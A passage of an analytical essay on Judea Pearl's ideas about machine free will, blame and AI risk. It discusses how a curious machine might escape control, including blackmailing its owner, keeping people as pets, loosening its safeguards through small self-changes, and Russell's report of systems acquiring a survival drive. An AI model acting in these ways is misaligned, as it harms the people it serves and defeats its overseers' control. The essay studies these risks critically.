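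Pearl said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that no test of free will exists yet. The only evidence he could suggest was whether robots played better football once they could reward, punish and blame each other. Such a match would measure whether talking about choices is useful, but wouldn't show whether the robots had free will in any deeper sense. But in the same interview, he applied his reasoning about the mini Turing test to free will and said that "faking it is having it".

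Language models have since made half of Pearl's evidence much weaker. A robot connected to one can easily say "You should have passed me the ball", because people have written many sentences like it. Better play would be stronger evidence. A fair experiment would let the opposing team exchange equally long messages that don't mention choices, and would check whether a blamed player corrects the right fault.

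### Calculating blame

Pearl's methods can also put a number on blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a framework that Joseph Halpern developed with Pearl. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a harmful outcome, they define the degree of blameworthiness as

δ × (N − extra cost) / N.

Here δ is the probability of the harm if the agent does a, minus its probability if the agent does a′. The extra cost is how much more a′ costs the agent than a. Either difference counts as zero if negative. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. The agent's overall blame is the highest value for any alternative a′.

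Suppose the self-driving car honks and drives on, with a 40% chance of injuring the pedestrian and no cost to itself or its passengers. It could instead have braked hard or swerved into parked cars. The costs below are in arbitrary units.

| Alternative | Chance of injury | Extra cost | δ | Blame if N = 40 | Blame if N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 5% | 2 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
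| Swerve into parked cars | 1% | 30 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

With N = 40, the car's blame is 0.35 × 38/40, or about 0.33, for not braking. Swerving would have been slightly safer for the pedestrian, but its cost removes most of the blame for not doing it. With N = 400, cost hardly matters and the car's blame is 0.36, for not swerving. If the car had braked, its blame with N = 40 would have been only about 0.01. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. They include it because most people wouldn't blame Bob for failing to save Tom if Bob would have had to die to do it.

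Which probabilities to use is also a matter of judgment. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may not know about a side effect because he was too lazy to read the warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let whoever assigns the blame use the probabilities the agent should have had. If the car's software rated honking as safe only because its developers had no data on drunk pedestrians, an investigator could reject its estimate.

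This formula mostly doesn't need the top rung of the ladder, although Pearl and Mackenzie say machines need that rung to evaluate blame. Once the costs are known, the formula compares the results of two interventions, which belongs to the middle rung. The top rung is necessary for judging what happened in a particular accident. If the car honked and injured the pedestrian, the probability that braking would have saved him is 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%, assuming that braking never injures anyone who would otherwise have escaped. That figure concerns whether the car's decision caused this injury, whereas the blame for the decision was settled when the car made it and doesn't depend on whether anyone was hurt.

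Intention also requires counterfactuals. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action been unable to affect that outcome. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis bombs a restaurant table to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch with Rufus and also dies. Louis would still have planted the bomb if it couldn't hurt Sibella, but not if it couldn't hurt Rufus. He therefore intended to kill only Rufus, though he may be to blame for both deaths.

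The formula gives odd results for groups. Once the two riflemen in the firing squad have heard the captain's signal, each knows that the other will shoot. Neither man's shot changes the probability of death, so both have zero blame under the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest treating the group as a single agent, whose blame would be close to 1, but leave open how to divide that blame among the members. The problem matters for machines because a car's decision may depend on its manufacturer, its programmers and its owner.

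### Does the machine deserve the blame?

An insurer could use this formula to assess a car that has no model of itself, just as an engineer can work out which bolt caused a bridge to collapse. So a machine isn't a moral agent just because someone can compute its blame, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't claim that it is. In a footnote, they set the free-will debate aside and assume that agents always have choices.

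Pearl's machine differs from the insurer's car because it runs the calculation on itself and changes its behaviour. That is enough to justify blaming it if the purpose of blame is to improve conduct. Brian Tomasik, a compatibilist who extends free will to animals and robots in varying degrees, argues that we should decide how to treat free will by considering the consequences of our attitude. On this view, whether it makes sense to blame a robot depends on whether it can learn from criticism. But many people think a murderer deserves blame even if he is about to die and blaming him will change nothing. Pearl's functional account doesn't explain why he would deserve it.

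Unlike a person, a machine has the excuse that someone designed it. Pearl lists "Because that's the way you programmed me" among the evasive answers it might give. The designers may well be to blame, and the formula applies to their decisions too, by comparing the software they wrote with software they could have written. But their blame doesn't automatically cancel the machine's, just as bad parenting doesn't always excuse an adult. The excuse is weaker for a machine that can revise what its designers gave it, as Pearl's can.

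Another objection is that moral responsibility requires consciousness. Commonweal cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguishes intelligence (what a system can do) from subjective experience, which he says gives people their moral standing. The philosopher Susan Schneider told the magazine that highly intelligent machines might not be conscious, since much of the brain's computation is unconscious.

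Pearl uses the word "consciousness" more loosely than Chalmers does. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that free will and consciousness both mean having a blueprint of oneself and being able to consider changes to it. A machine could have such a blueprint without any experience in Chalmers's sense. Chalmers's remark doesn't show that an unconscious machine can't have duties, because it is about moral standing (what others owe to a being) rather than moral agency (what the being owes to others). *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) goes further and uses language models' responses to moral dilemmas to dispute that responsibility requires consciousness.

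Pearl's view faces a more specific problem if machines can't suffer. He thinks a machine can easily acquire compassion because it can use its model of itself to represent someone else, including that person's pain. But if the machine has never felt pain, its model of itself doesn't include any. It would have to learn about human pain separately, as a doctor learns about illnesses she has never had. That may be possible, but it isn't the easy route he describes. Punishment also can't serve as retribution if the offender can't suffer, though sending a robot footballer to the bench may still correct its play.

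Ordinary opinion may favor the objectors, though it doesn't settle the matter. In *When Do Robots have Free Will*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2021) studied how people's judgments about free will in humanoid robots relate to their judgments about consciousness. Eddy Nahmias introduced this research with an invented case from Japan, in which a patient asked a care robot for a fatal overdose, the robot agreed, and people held it responsible (Conscious Entities, *Feeling free*, 2019). A hospital facing such a case would need to decide whether the robot was responsible, even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it was conscious.

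### Could the program have done otherwise?

Incompatibilists believe that nobody acts freely if earlier events determine the action. A deterministic program in the same state with the same input will always do the same thing, so they deny that it could have done otherwise. Pearl's counterfactuals don't contradict this. When a self-driving car calculates what would have happened if it had braked, it replaces the equation for its own action, which doesn't show that the original equation could have produced braking.

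Compatibilists reply that this kind of possibility doesn't matter. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Daniel Dennett (2019) accepts the cartoon character Dilbert's description of people as "moist robots", made only of tiny biochemical machines, but insists that we are still autonomous. He rejects Dilbert's advice to relax and let things happen. People who deliberate often behave differently from people who don't, even if physics determines both.

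Christian List, a philosopher who discussed his work on Preposterous Universe, defends compatibilism by distinguishing levels of description. A complete description of the robot footballer's transistors leaves only one possible pass. But a description of its goals, beliefs and options fits many different arrangements of transistors, some of which lead to a pass to Joe and others to Charlie. At that level, both passes are open. List argues that this is the right level for agency, because a description of transistors doesn't include choices.

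An incompatibilist can answer that the second option exists only because the description leaves out details. This objection is serious, but it applies equally to a person whose neurons determine what he does. Anyone who raises it only against machines must show that human brains escape determinism in a way that makes people free. Randomness wouldn't be enough, since a programmer could connect the robot to a random-number generator without making it any more responsible. List's argument therefore defends Pearl's view better than calling free will an illusion does, because it treats the robot's options as real at the level where the robot deliberates.

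### Agents that nobody gave a causal model

*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies this tradition to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to carry out plans. Frank Martela builds on List's theory and on Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. As ZME Science's *Does AI have free will* explains, he requires a system with functional free will to act on intentions, have more than one real option, and act because of its own states rather than chance or outside force.

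Martela concludes that two systems meet these conditions: Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day drones. According to The Debrief, he expects his approach to apply broadly to other systems but examined only these two, so his evidence about real agents comes from Voyager alone. He also argues that we need to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them. That is a good reason to describe them in those terms, but it doesn't establish that they have free will, since people also find it useful to say that a simple chess program wants to protect its queen.

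Martela's conclusion doesn't refute Pearl, because it rests on conditions that are easier to meet than Pearl's. They require deliberation and foresight, but not a model of one's own software or the ability to work out what would have happened after a different choice. An agent could meet all of them and still be unable to learn the right lesson from being told "You shouldn't have woken me up".

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a review of *The Book of Why* for Boston Review, denies that causal and counterfactual reasoning can be separated so easily. Someone holding a precious lamp over a stone floor decides not to drop it because it would shatter. He must then also accept that it would have shattered if he had let go. Maudlin concludes that nobody can think causally without thinking counterfactually, and he finds Pearl's discussion of free will imprecise. If he is right, any agent that plans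 by predicting consequences can already reason about simple counterfactuals. Prediction is enough in the case of the lamp, because the mechanism is obvious and nothing that happens later changes the answer, but it isn't enough in general. In the earlier example of a drug trial, experiments revealed the average effect of a treatment but not whether a particular patient would have survived without it.

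It is more useful to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades systems by how they choose actions, predict results and adapt. It places language models at the level of systems that use correlations between prompts and responses, and self-driving cars at the level of systems that model how actions change the world. A thermostat doesn't qualify as an agent because it can't adapt. On such a scale, Pearl's self-reviewing machine would rank higher than an agent that only plans ahead.

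Memory is a weak point for agents built on language models. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the characters in one well-known simulation count as agents within it, because they plan and act on their motivations and past experience. But the characters sometimes retrieve the wrong memory or invent events. Such an agent could regret something it never did, and then try to fix software that was working properly.

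Martela's work weakens the claim that a programmer must supply an explicit causal model. If an agent built on a language model can explain its choices, accept a correction and apply it sensibly in new situations, Pearl has no grounds for denying it functional free will just because nobody gave it a causal diagram, since he said that faking free will is having it. He could still argue that the agent must have learned a causal model during training. That would preserve his view that agency requires causal models, but not the view that language models can't acquire them.

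### Able to choose evil

Martela wants developers to give these systems a moral compass, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. Pearl thinks this is possible, and expects machines to distinguish good from evil at least as reliably as people do. He rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to injure a human being, because systems of fixed rules run into contradictions. He would instead give machines empathy, long-term prediction and self-restraint, and let them make their own decisions.

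That freedom includes the freedom to do wrong. Pearl told Quanta Magazine that evil is the belief that one's greed or grievance overrides society's norms. He said a person has something like a software module that allows him to satisfy his hunger, and others, such as compassion, that lead him to respect other people. A robot would be capable of evil if it consistently ignored the components that maintain its norms, whether those were programmed in or learned from experience.

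By this definition, a robot without compassion might be dangerous, but it wouldn't be evil, because it would have no compassion to ignore. Evil requires the same ability that Pearl wants machines to use to resist temptation. The robot footballer overrules a bad reaction by noticing its intention and doing something else, and a machine that can do this could also notice a compassionate intention and overrule it. So a machine that knows the difference between good and evil won't necessarily choose good.

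## How Pearl thinks such a machine could escape control

Pearl thinks a curious machine could escape control even if it isn't evil. In two interviews in 2026, he argued that the kind of play that makes a baby intelligent would also give a machine a reason to control people. In 2023, he had described another route, in which a machine tries out domination as it might try out a new theory, and decides to keep it.

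### The baby in the crib

Pearl's model of an explorer is a baby that bangs its toys until it learns that the green ones make noise and the yellow ones don't, and can then suck its pacifier in peace. He told The Peterman Pod that babies are born restless and stay that way until they control their surroundings or have the illusion that they do.

The host suggested building a robot baby that plays with toys at random and feeds what it learns into a language model. "That is indeed the danger," Pearl replied. He imagines that a robot with a baby's craving for control would notice that humans seem to act outside its control. This would make it feel useless, so it would try to turn them into its pets. He mentions blackmail as one method. A robot that has a lot of data about a man and understands his fears could threaten to tell his wife what he has been thinking.

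He made the same argument to Harris, who had asked why some researchers doubt that a machine could form goals nobody anticipated. If a machine has to play with its surroundings to understand them, Pearl asked, what would prevent it from playing with us? Together, the two interviews give the following argument:

1. A generally intelligent machine must explore its surroundings to find out how they work.
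2. It explores because of a built-in urge to feel in control.
3. People are part of its surroundings.
4. The machine therefore has a reason to learn to control people.
5. No known design guarantees that it won't act on that reason.

Step 5 comes from Pearl's answer to a question about alignment, which means making a machine's goals and behaviour match what people want. He told Harris that he couldn't imagine a design that would assure our survival. Harris then described a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, for a machine that is always unsure what people want and keeps trying to find out. Pearl called this "a nice frame" but saw nothing to stop a new species from getting round such guidelines.

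Even if all five steps are correct, the machine might have only a weak reason to take control, or lack the means to do so. Most people would like more control over their boss or neighbours, but compassion, fear or lack of power usually stops them from taking it. Pearl wants to give machines empathy and self-restraint, but he argues that nobody can be sure these would outweigh a machine's reason to take control.

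### The makers' dilemma

Pearl objects to the obvious solution of leaving out the urge for control, because the environment may change and a machine without the urge would have no reason to learn about it again. He compares such a machine to a monkey, which he says works for bananas but has no curiosity about how they grow, and loses interest when the reward is taken away. Pearl hypothesizes that monkeys never discovered Maxwell's equations because they lack our innate desire for control.

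The makers therefore lose control of the machine if they build in the urge, because they are part of what it wants to control. But if they leave the urge out, they fail to reproduce human intelligence, because people are curious.

Pearl is probably wrong that curiosity separates physicists from monkeys. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle. The monkeys learned to take it apart and kept doing so for days without a food reward, which suggests that they are curious too. Curiosity may still be necessary for general intelligence, which is all that Pearl claims with any confidence, but the comparison with monkeys doesn't support that claim.

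How much it matters to leave out the urge depends on what the makers want. Pearl studies intelligence to understand himself, and he defines general intelligence as acting like you and me, so a machine without human curiosity would be a failure for him. A hospital that wants a better cancer treatment might not mind. *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*, from EuroZprávy.cz, describes an early 2026 Nature article by researchers who think autonomy is important for moral responsibility but not required for intelligence. They argue that a system that only answered questions, like the oracle at Delphi, would still be intelligent if its answers were right.

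An oracle couldn't pass Pearl's test for an automated scientist, because such a scientist has to run experiments. But a machine can run experiments without an urge for control. The Peterman Pod's host asked whether a fleet of robots doing undirected experiments and pooling their data could supply some of what language models lack. Pearl answered "Sure", though he still wanted to know how people do it. Random experiments would be wasteful, since even ten yes-or-no variables allow tens of thousands of them. A program could avoid most of that effort by calculating which experiment would be most informative, and people could approve each experiment before the robots ran it. Pearl's answer weakens step 2 because it allows exploration without the urge that makes exploration dangerous.

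Other researchers reject the first half of the dilemma. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, agrees with Pearl that a truly intelligent machine must learn from experience as a child does. But in IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he says we should raise such machines instead of controlling them. Children who see compassion and fairness adopt those values, and he expects machines to do the same. He warns that treating machines as enemies could give them good reason to resist.

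Sutton's comparison leaves out what the child contributes. Babies are born to particular parents, depend on them for years and usually care about them. A robot that copied only a baby's restlessness might watch the same examples of kindness and learn mainly how people respond to kindness, which would help it control them. Sutton may be right that upbringing matters, but somebody would first have to build a machine that responds to upbringing as a child does.

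Leaving out the urge might not be enough, because machines could also acquire human drives through training. In *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, Russell told Sinha that developers train AI systems to imitate people, and that much of what people do comes from a strong desire to survive. Russell says experiments increasingly show systems picking up that desire and pursuing their own survival. If so, language models could pick up a drive from human writing, as Pearl thinks they do with answers, and their makers would face the danger without having decided to build a curious machine.

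### Predicting people and ruling them

Pearl uses "understanding" and "control" almost interchangeably when he talks about the crib. There's little difference with toys, since a baby that knows which toys make noise can make noise whenever it likes, but understanding people is very different from controlling them.

Suppose a house robot tries to predict whether its owner will go out in the evening. The table below shows how often the robot can be right and how much influence it has, measured as the highest probability of his going out that it can bring about minus the lowest.

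| Situation | Correct predictions | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| He follows a routine that the robot has learned | 100% | 0 |
| He decides on a whim, as if by tossing a coin | 50% | 0 |
| He decides on a whim, but the robot can lock the door | 100% if it locks the door | 0.5 |
| The robot blackmails him, and he does whatever it says | 100% | 1 |

A machine could want to predict people without wanting to control them. A robot whose owner follows an evening routine has no reason to interfere if it only wants to make correct predictions. It would have a reason to if it wanted influence, because nothing it does currently changes his evenings.

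The desire to predict could still cause harm. If the owner decides on a whim whether to go out, watching him for longer won't improve the robot's predictions, but the robot can be right every time by locking him in and predicting that he'll stay home. Its designers could prevent this by counting only predictions of what he does when the robot leaves him alone. In Pearl's notation, the robot would have to estimate P(he goes out | do(robot does nothing)), and locking the door wouldn't improve its score. But the robot would then have no incentive to learn how its own actions affect him, including that its vacuum cleaner wakes him up.

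Pearl's argument works only if the machine wants influence over people or is free to do anything to make them predictable. He doesn't explain why general intelligence requires either. But human curiosity about animals gives his argument some support. Biologists bear mice no ill will, but they keep them in cages because that makes them easier to study. A machine much more capable than people might treat us similarly if its designers rewarded it only for gaining knowledge.

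Curiosity can also be satisfied. Pearl's baby calms down once it understands the toys, and engineers could design a machine that stops exploring when its predictions are good enough. They could also confine it to one laboratory and limit the number of experiments. Pearl would answer that the environment changes, and that people change faster than toys do. But a machine can handle change by exploring again when its predictions fail, under the same limits on its experiments.

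The urge is even harder to predict because, as Pearl remarked, an illusion of control is enough to satisfy it. He told The Peterman Pod about societies that sacrificed children because they believed this would bring rain. He also described a battered wife who can't control her husband, so she tries to control herself, hoping that a better dinner will make him less violent. In both cases, the need to feel in control leads people to a false theory of how the world works.

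The wife's urge leads her to change her own behaviour, so a robot with the same urge might adapt to people instead of dominating them. But the societies that sacrificed children did terrible harm without gaining any influence over the weather. A machine with a mistaken theory of people could likewise hurt them for nothing, so limiting its actual power over them wouldn't be enough to keep them safe.

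### Domination as a small change

In 2023, Pearl made an argument that doesn't depend on the crib. Mackenzie asked him whether regret could still equip a machine to make ethical judgments, as their book had suggested. Pearl expected regret and responsibility to be part of general AI but didn't know where this would lead. He said the new species of machine might decide it wanted to dominate the world, however well people programmed the "guards of responsibility".

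Pearl connected this with the local changes he expects machine scientists to make to their theories. Domination could be one of those changes. The machine might try it, "decide it's fun, and pursue it with vigor".

Scientists keep a change to a theory if it makes the theory fit the evidence better. A new goal has to pass some other test, and Pearl's argument depends on which test the machine uses. If the machine judges domination by its existing goals, including its guards of responsibility, it should reject it, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her children. When Pearl says that the machine might find domination fun, he assumes that something other than the guards ultimately determines its goals. That could happen in a badly designed machine, but he doesn't show that it would happen in every machine.

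A series of small changes might still get past safeguards that would stop a large one. Suppose a self-driving car is not allowed to override its passengers. It first allows itself an exception for emergencies, then one for preventing emergencies, and then one for passengers who often cause them. Each rule is slightly looser than the one before, but the last allows what the original rule prohibited. The car would avoid this if it compared every change with the original rule instead of the latest version.

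The risk also grows with the number of changes. If each change has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently weakening the guards, the probability that at least one does so is about 10% after 1,000 changes and 63% after 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and regular inspections could keep the real risk much lower. A machine that constantly revises itself therefore needs either guards it can't edit or people who check its revisions.

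### Machines that improve themselves

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. When Harris asked whether he took this worry seriously, Pearl said "Absolutely" and added that he saw no "computational impediments to that horrifying dream". He also thought such a machine could acquire free will, consciousness and a desire to play around with people.

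A lack of computational impediments doesn't determine how fast this would happen, and Pearl's theory suggests some limits on the speed. Past observations alone generally can't show what a new action will do, and experiments on patients, crops or economies take time. A machine could test changes to its own software much faster, so it might improve rapidly as a programmer but still have to wait years for the results of a cancer trial.

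Self-improvement is also difficult because a machine has only a rough blueprint of itself, so it can't foresee all the effects of changing its software. Some changes would make the machine worse and slow its progress. Others might make it more capable but accidentally damage its safeguards. A machine could therefore become dangerous without trying out domination or finding it fun.

### Neanderthals, pets and a benevolent god

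Pearl argues that a new species might dominate the old one because this has happened before. He told Mackenzie that Homo sapiens "extinguished" all the other forms of human, including the Neanderthals and Homo erectus, and asked him to imagine what a machine ten million times smarter could do.

Scientists still disagree about how much competition with our ancestors contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, compared with a changing climate and their small numbers. The two groups also interbred, and many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA. The last known fossils of Homo erectus, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old, and Homo sapiens probably hadn't reached the island by then.

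The comparison assumes a rivalry that machines need not have, even if Pearl were right about the extinctions. Homo sapiens and Neanderthals hunted the same animals and lived in the same valleys. Evolution gave both species hunger and a drive to reproduce, because ancestors without these left no descendants. People don't have to give machines either of these drives. The comparison would be closer for machines that copy themselves, since those that took over more computers would leave more copies. Russell told Sinha that uncontrolled self-replication is one of the things we should simply forbid.

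Russell makes a comparison that doesn't depend on rivalry. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says that chimpanzees can't understand how humans could make them extinct, because they can't comprehend nuclear weapons. People might be just as unable to understand what a superintelligent machine could do to them. This is a good reason to doubt that we would recognise the danger in time, but unlike Pearl's crib argument, it doesn't explain why the machine would want to harm us.

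That motive fits the comparison to pets better than the comparison to Neanderthals. A machine that wants to play with people and feel in control of them has a reason to keep them alive, while one that competes with them for land or electricity might not. Being kept as pets would still be a catastrophe for human freedom, but preventing it would require different safeguards, because a machine could obey every rule against killing and still make all our decisions for us.

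Near the end of his conversation with The Peterman Pod, Pearl briefly considered a happier possibility. He said people had lived for thousands of years with the illusion of a God, so it might be nice to have a real one, a just and almighty robot. He said we would even know exactly which sacrifice to make for each request. This was the first time he had thought about it, he said, and he added, "Maybe it's gonna be good."

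Nothing in the crib argument would make the robot just, so its benevolence would have to come from the empathy that Pearl wants to program. His joke about sacrifices does describe a real form of control, because people who knew which actions would persuade the robot to grant a request would have some influence over it, unlike the people who sacrificed children for rain. But an almighty robot could change its terms at any time, and people could not stop it.

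### What causal reasoning adds to the danger

In Pearl's argument, a machine wants control because it has an urge to explore. Any capable machine with that urge would want control, whether or not it could reason about counterfactuals. Some researchers argue that almost any ambitious goal would create a similar motive, even without curiosity. Causal reasoning matters more for whether a machine could gain control.

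Blackmail illustrates the difference. A robot that learns by trial and error might discover that threats work, but its first attempts would probably be clumsy, and its owner could switch it off after one of them. A robot with a causal model of its owner could work out in advance which secret he most wants to keep, what he would do if threatened and whether he would have obeyed without a threat, so it could succeed the first time, even if nobody had blackmailed him before.

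The small-changes argument relies more directly on causal models, because they let a machine replace one part of its theory or its software and predict what follows. The machine could also imagine domination and foresee the harm before anyone suffered it. A machine without a causal model would have to try domination in the real world to learn what it was like, which would give people more chances to notice and stop it.

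## How much risk Pearl sees, and why he gives no probability

In 2018, Pearl thought that machines able to reflect on their own actions would calm people's fears about AI. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, the last chapter of *The Book of Why*, he mentions Elon Musk's warning that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and asks whether strong AI is a Pandora's box that we should leave closed. He answers that we haven't yet made machines that think, but we can, we will and we should. His view that we should make them depends on his belief that machines can learn to tell good from evil.

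Pearl writes that once people have built a moral robot, "many apocalyptic visions start to recede into irrelevance". He says such a machine would assign guilt and credit better than people do, and that people might learn from it as chess and Go players learn from their programs. He ends the book by calling it "a wonderful companion for our species" and "AI's first and best gift to humanity".

Pearl's hopeful ending describes a machine that already has good morals. He doesn't estimate how likely people are to build a bad one first, so he isn't predicting that all will go well.

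Pearl criticised machines that nobody can inspect in two collections from the same period. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with leading AI researchers, he calls the field's concentration on deep learning and its "non-transparent structures" a hang-up. His essay in Edge's *Possible Minds* discusses the limits of opaque learning machines, though he says they give the right results most of the time. Opacity matters for safety because a programmer who can't see why a network failed doesn't know how to fix it.

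### From concern to alarm

By 2019, Pearl was worried about more than opacity. When Lex Fridman asked on his podcast whether he had concerns about the future of AI, Pearl said that we were building a new species that could exceed our capabilities and "breed itself and take over the world". He said nobody knew how much control we had over it, or even what controlling it would mean. Russell's *Human Compatible*, published the same year, set out the problem of keeping power over machines more powerful than ourselves. Pearl wrote in an endorsement that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns".

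He sounded calmer in April 2022, when he told the Spanish magazine XL Weekly (2022) that thinking machines could turn out to be frightening or extremely convenient, but that for now they were simply new. He compared them to children, whom parents raise in the hope that they will acquire the family's values. Any son might become another Putin, he said, but it usually works out.

Pearl gave up this comparison between AI and teenagers in September 2023. "I used to feel safe about AI," he told Mackenzie. He explained that we take our chances with teenagers, who think much faster than we do, and that education works most of the time. But with AI, he said, the teenagers are a hundred million times faster than their parents and have access to a hundred million times as much knowledge. He said evolution had never accelerated like this, and that he didn't know how to begin talking about control.

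His recollection makes the change look sharper than it was, since he had already called the new species uncontrolled in 2019. He already thought a takeover was possible, but by 2023 he had lost his main reason for expecting things to go well anyway. In January 2026 he told Harris that he saw no computational impediment to the "horrifying dream" of a machine that improves itself and escapes us.

### What was wrong with the teenagers

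A machine running at Pearl's figure of a hundred million times human speed would get through eighteen years of thinking in about six seconds. The figure is not a measurement, and elsewhere in the same interview he describes the machine as a million times more powerful than people or ten million times smarter. But even a millionfold advantage would shorten the machine's childhood to less than ten minutes, leaving the people raising it little time to notice that something is going wrong.

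Speed alone doesn't make it impossible to bring up a machine like a child, though. Children learn much of what they know about values from other people, who would still talk at their usual pace. Developers can also stop a machine between lessons and examine it, which parents can't do with a child. The difference in knowledge may be the harder problem. Parents often catch a child lying because they know more about the world. A machine that knew far more than its teachers could tell them whatever they hoped to hear, and they might never find out that it was lying.

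The comparison also depends on how much damage one failure can do. Suppose one upbringing in a thousand goes badly. Among a thousand people, there will typically be one dangerous person and 999 others who can restrain him. If a company raises one machine and makes a thousand copies, there is a 99.9% chance that all of them are fine and a 0.1% chance that all of them are dangerous, with no good copies to restrain them. People therefore have much less reason to accept the same failure rate in machines.

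Pearl told Mackenzie that "we don't even have the metaphors" for understanding how dangerous general AI would be. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had described a metaphor as a way of mapping an unfamiliar problem onto a familiar one whose answers we already know, and said that all our intelligence is built on this. Children are familiar, and parents have a long record of how often they turn out well. His newer comparisons, such as the curious baby in the crib and the Neanderthals, illustrate how a machine might escape control, but not how often it would happen. Without the comparison to teenagers, Pearl had no familiar case from which to estimate the risk.

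### Possible, with no number attached

Harris complained to Pearl that the people running the major AI companies put the risk of destroying our future at about 20% and still go as fast as they can. Pearl answered that someone who says 20% or 5% "cannot put a number there", because we have no technical instrument to predict whether we can control such a machine. He is fairly sure only that nothing in theory prevents people from creating a species that dominates us.

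That claim is compatible with almost any probability. Nothing prevents a coin from landing heads, which has a chance of 1 in 2, or a well-shuffled pack of cards from coming out in perfect order, which has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10<sup>67</sup>.

Harris gave a good example of a technical instrument. Before the first atomic test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the hot gas would lose more energy as radiation than fusing nitrogen would release. They could call the danger negligible because they had equations for both quantities. Nobody has comparable equations for what a machine much more intelligent than its makers will try to do.

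Other researchers do give numbers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, estimates in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is about a 50% chance "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He says he isn't claiming precision. He uses the figure to emphasise that researchers haven't resolved several of the most basic debates about AI. He doesn't expect them to do so until it is too late to change course, so he wants developers to pause now.

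### Can a Bayesian refuse?

It seems odd for Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, to ask for an instrument. Experts often supply the numbers in these networks from judgment, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he defined probability as "a degree of uncertainty that an agent has about the world", which a person can have without measuring anything.

There is a standard way to find out Pearl's probability. Suppose a questioner offers him a prize for his grandchildren and lets him choose whether they win it if people still control their machines in 2100, or if someone draws a white ball from an urn in which 80 of the 100 balls are white. If he prefers the urn, the questioner replaces white balls with black ones until he has no preference. The proportion of white balls is then his probability that people will keep control.

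Pearl and Fridman agreed that evolution had produced a species like ours only once, but Pearl added that "sample of one doesn't mean poverty of knowledge", since people also have theories. He therefore can't object that history offers too few cases. If he means that nobody can have a degree of belief about catastrophe, he is contradicting his own account of probability.

Pearl's argument is stronger if he means that other people would learn very little from the number. Compare an ordinary coin with a bent coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from always tails to always heads. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50% for both. After three heads in a row, it is still 50% for the ordinary coin but 80% for the bent one. The initial 50% for the ordinary coin is based on knowledge of how coins behave, while the 50% for the bent coin reflects ignorance and changes with almost any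 evidence. Irving's 50% is much more like the bent coin's, as he more or less says. He and Pearl therefore disagree less about the state of the evidence than about whether to express it as a number.

A single probability also doesn't show what people could do about the risk. In this invented example, two forecasters think there is a 50% chance that developers will pause, and that nothing else affects both the pause and the outcome.

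| | Chance of catastrophe with a pause | Chance of catastrophe without one | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Forecaster A should campaign for a pause, while forecaster B thinks it would achieve nothing. A government that heard only "50%" from each of them couldn't tell their views apart. It needs to know P(catastrophe | do(pause)), the probability of catastrophe if it intervenes to impose a pause, and under Pearl's theory, working that out requires causal assumptions. Irving clearly believes that a pause would help, but his reasons are more useful to a government than his 50%.

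Pearl's early work suggests how to make such estimates more informative. A Bayesian network breaks one difficult probability into several that an expert can judge separately. For loss of control, these might be the chance that someone builds AGI, the chance that it seeks control if built, and the chance that it then overcomes every safeguard. If an expert can say only that each is between 10% and 90%, their product could be anything from 0.1% to 73%. That range is too wide to settle much, but the breakdown at least shows which questions need research. Pearl accepts judgment as an input when people are willing to defend it, so he could fairly ask anyone who says 5% to defend the separate probabilities behind that figure.

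Pearl's refusal to give a probability makes his warning less useful, however. "Possible" covers both the pack of cards and the coin, and a government deciding how much to spend on safety would treat these very differently. His alarm makes sense only if he thinks the risk is far greater than that of the cards. He could say so without claiming precision, for example by stating whether he would be surprised to learn that the true risk was below one in a thousand.

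### Misuse now, a new species later

Pearl distinguishes two dangers from AI, so he can be alarmed even though he doesn't expect language models to reach AGI, however large they become. In 2023, he told Mackenzie that ChatGPT was already dangerous because dictators or greedy businesses could use it to combine and distort data and so control part of the population. This danger doesn't require the program to understand anything, since the people misusing it supply the goals. The other danger is a general AI that acts for itself, which he thinks requires causal reasoning of a kind that language models lack.

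The division leaves out accidents. A program that learned from the misleading hospital records in the earlier drug example might recommend the drug for everyone, and more patients would die than if nobody took it. Nobody would have misused the program, and it would be far from AGI. Pearl has written a lot about errors like this, so he probably left accidents out because he was answering a question about ethical guidelines.

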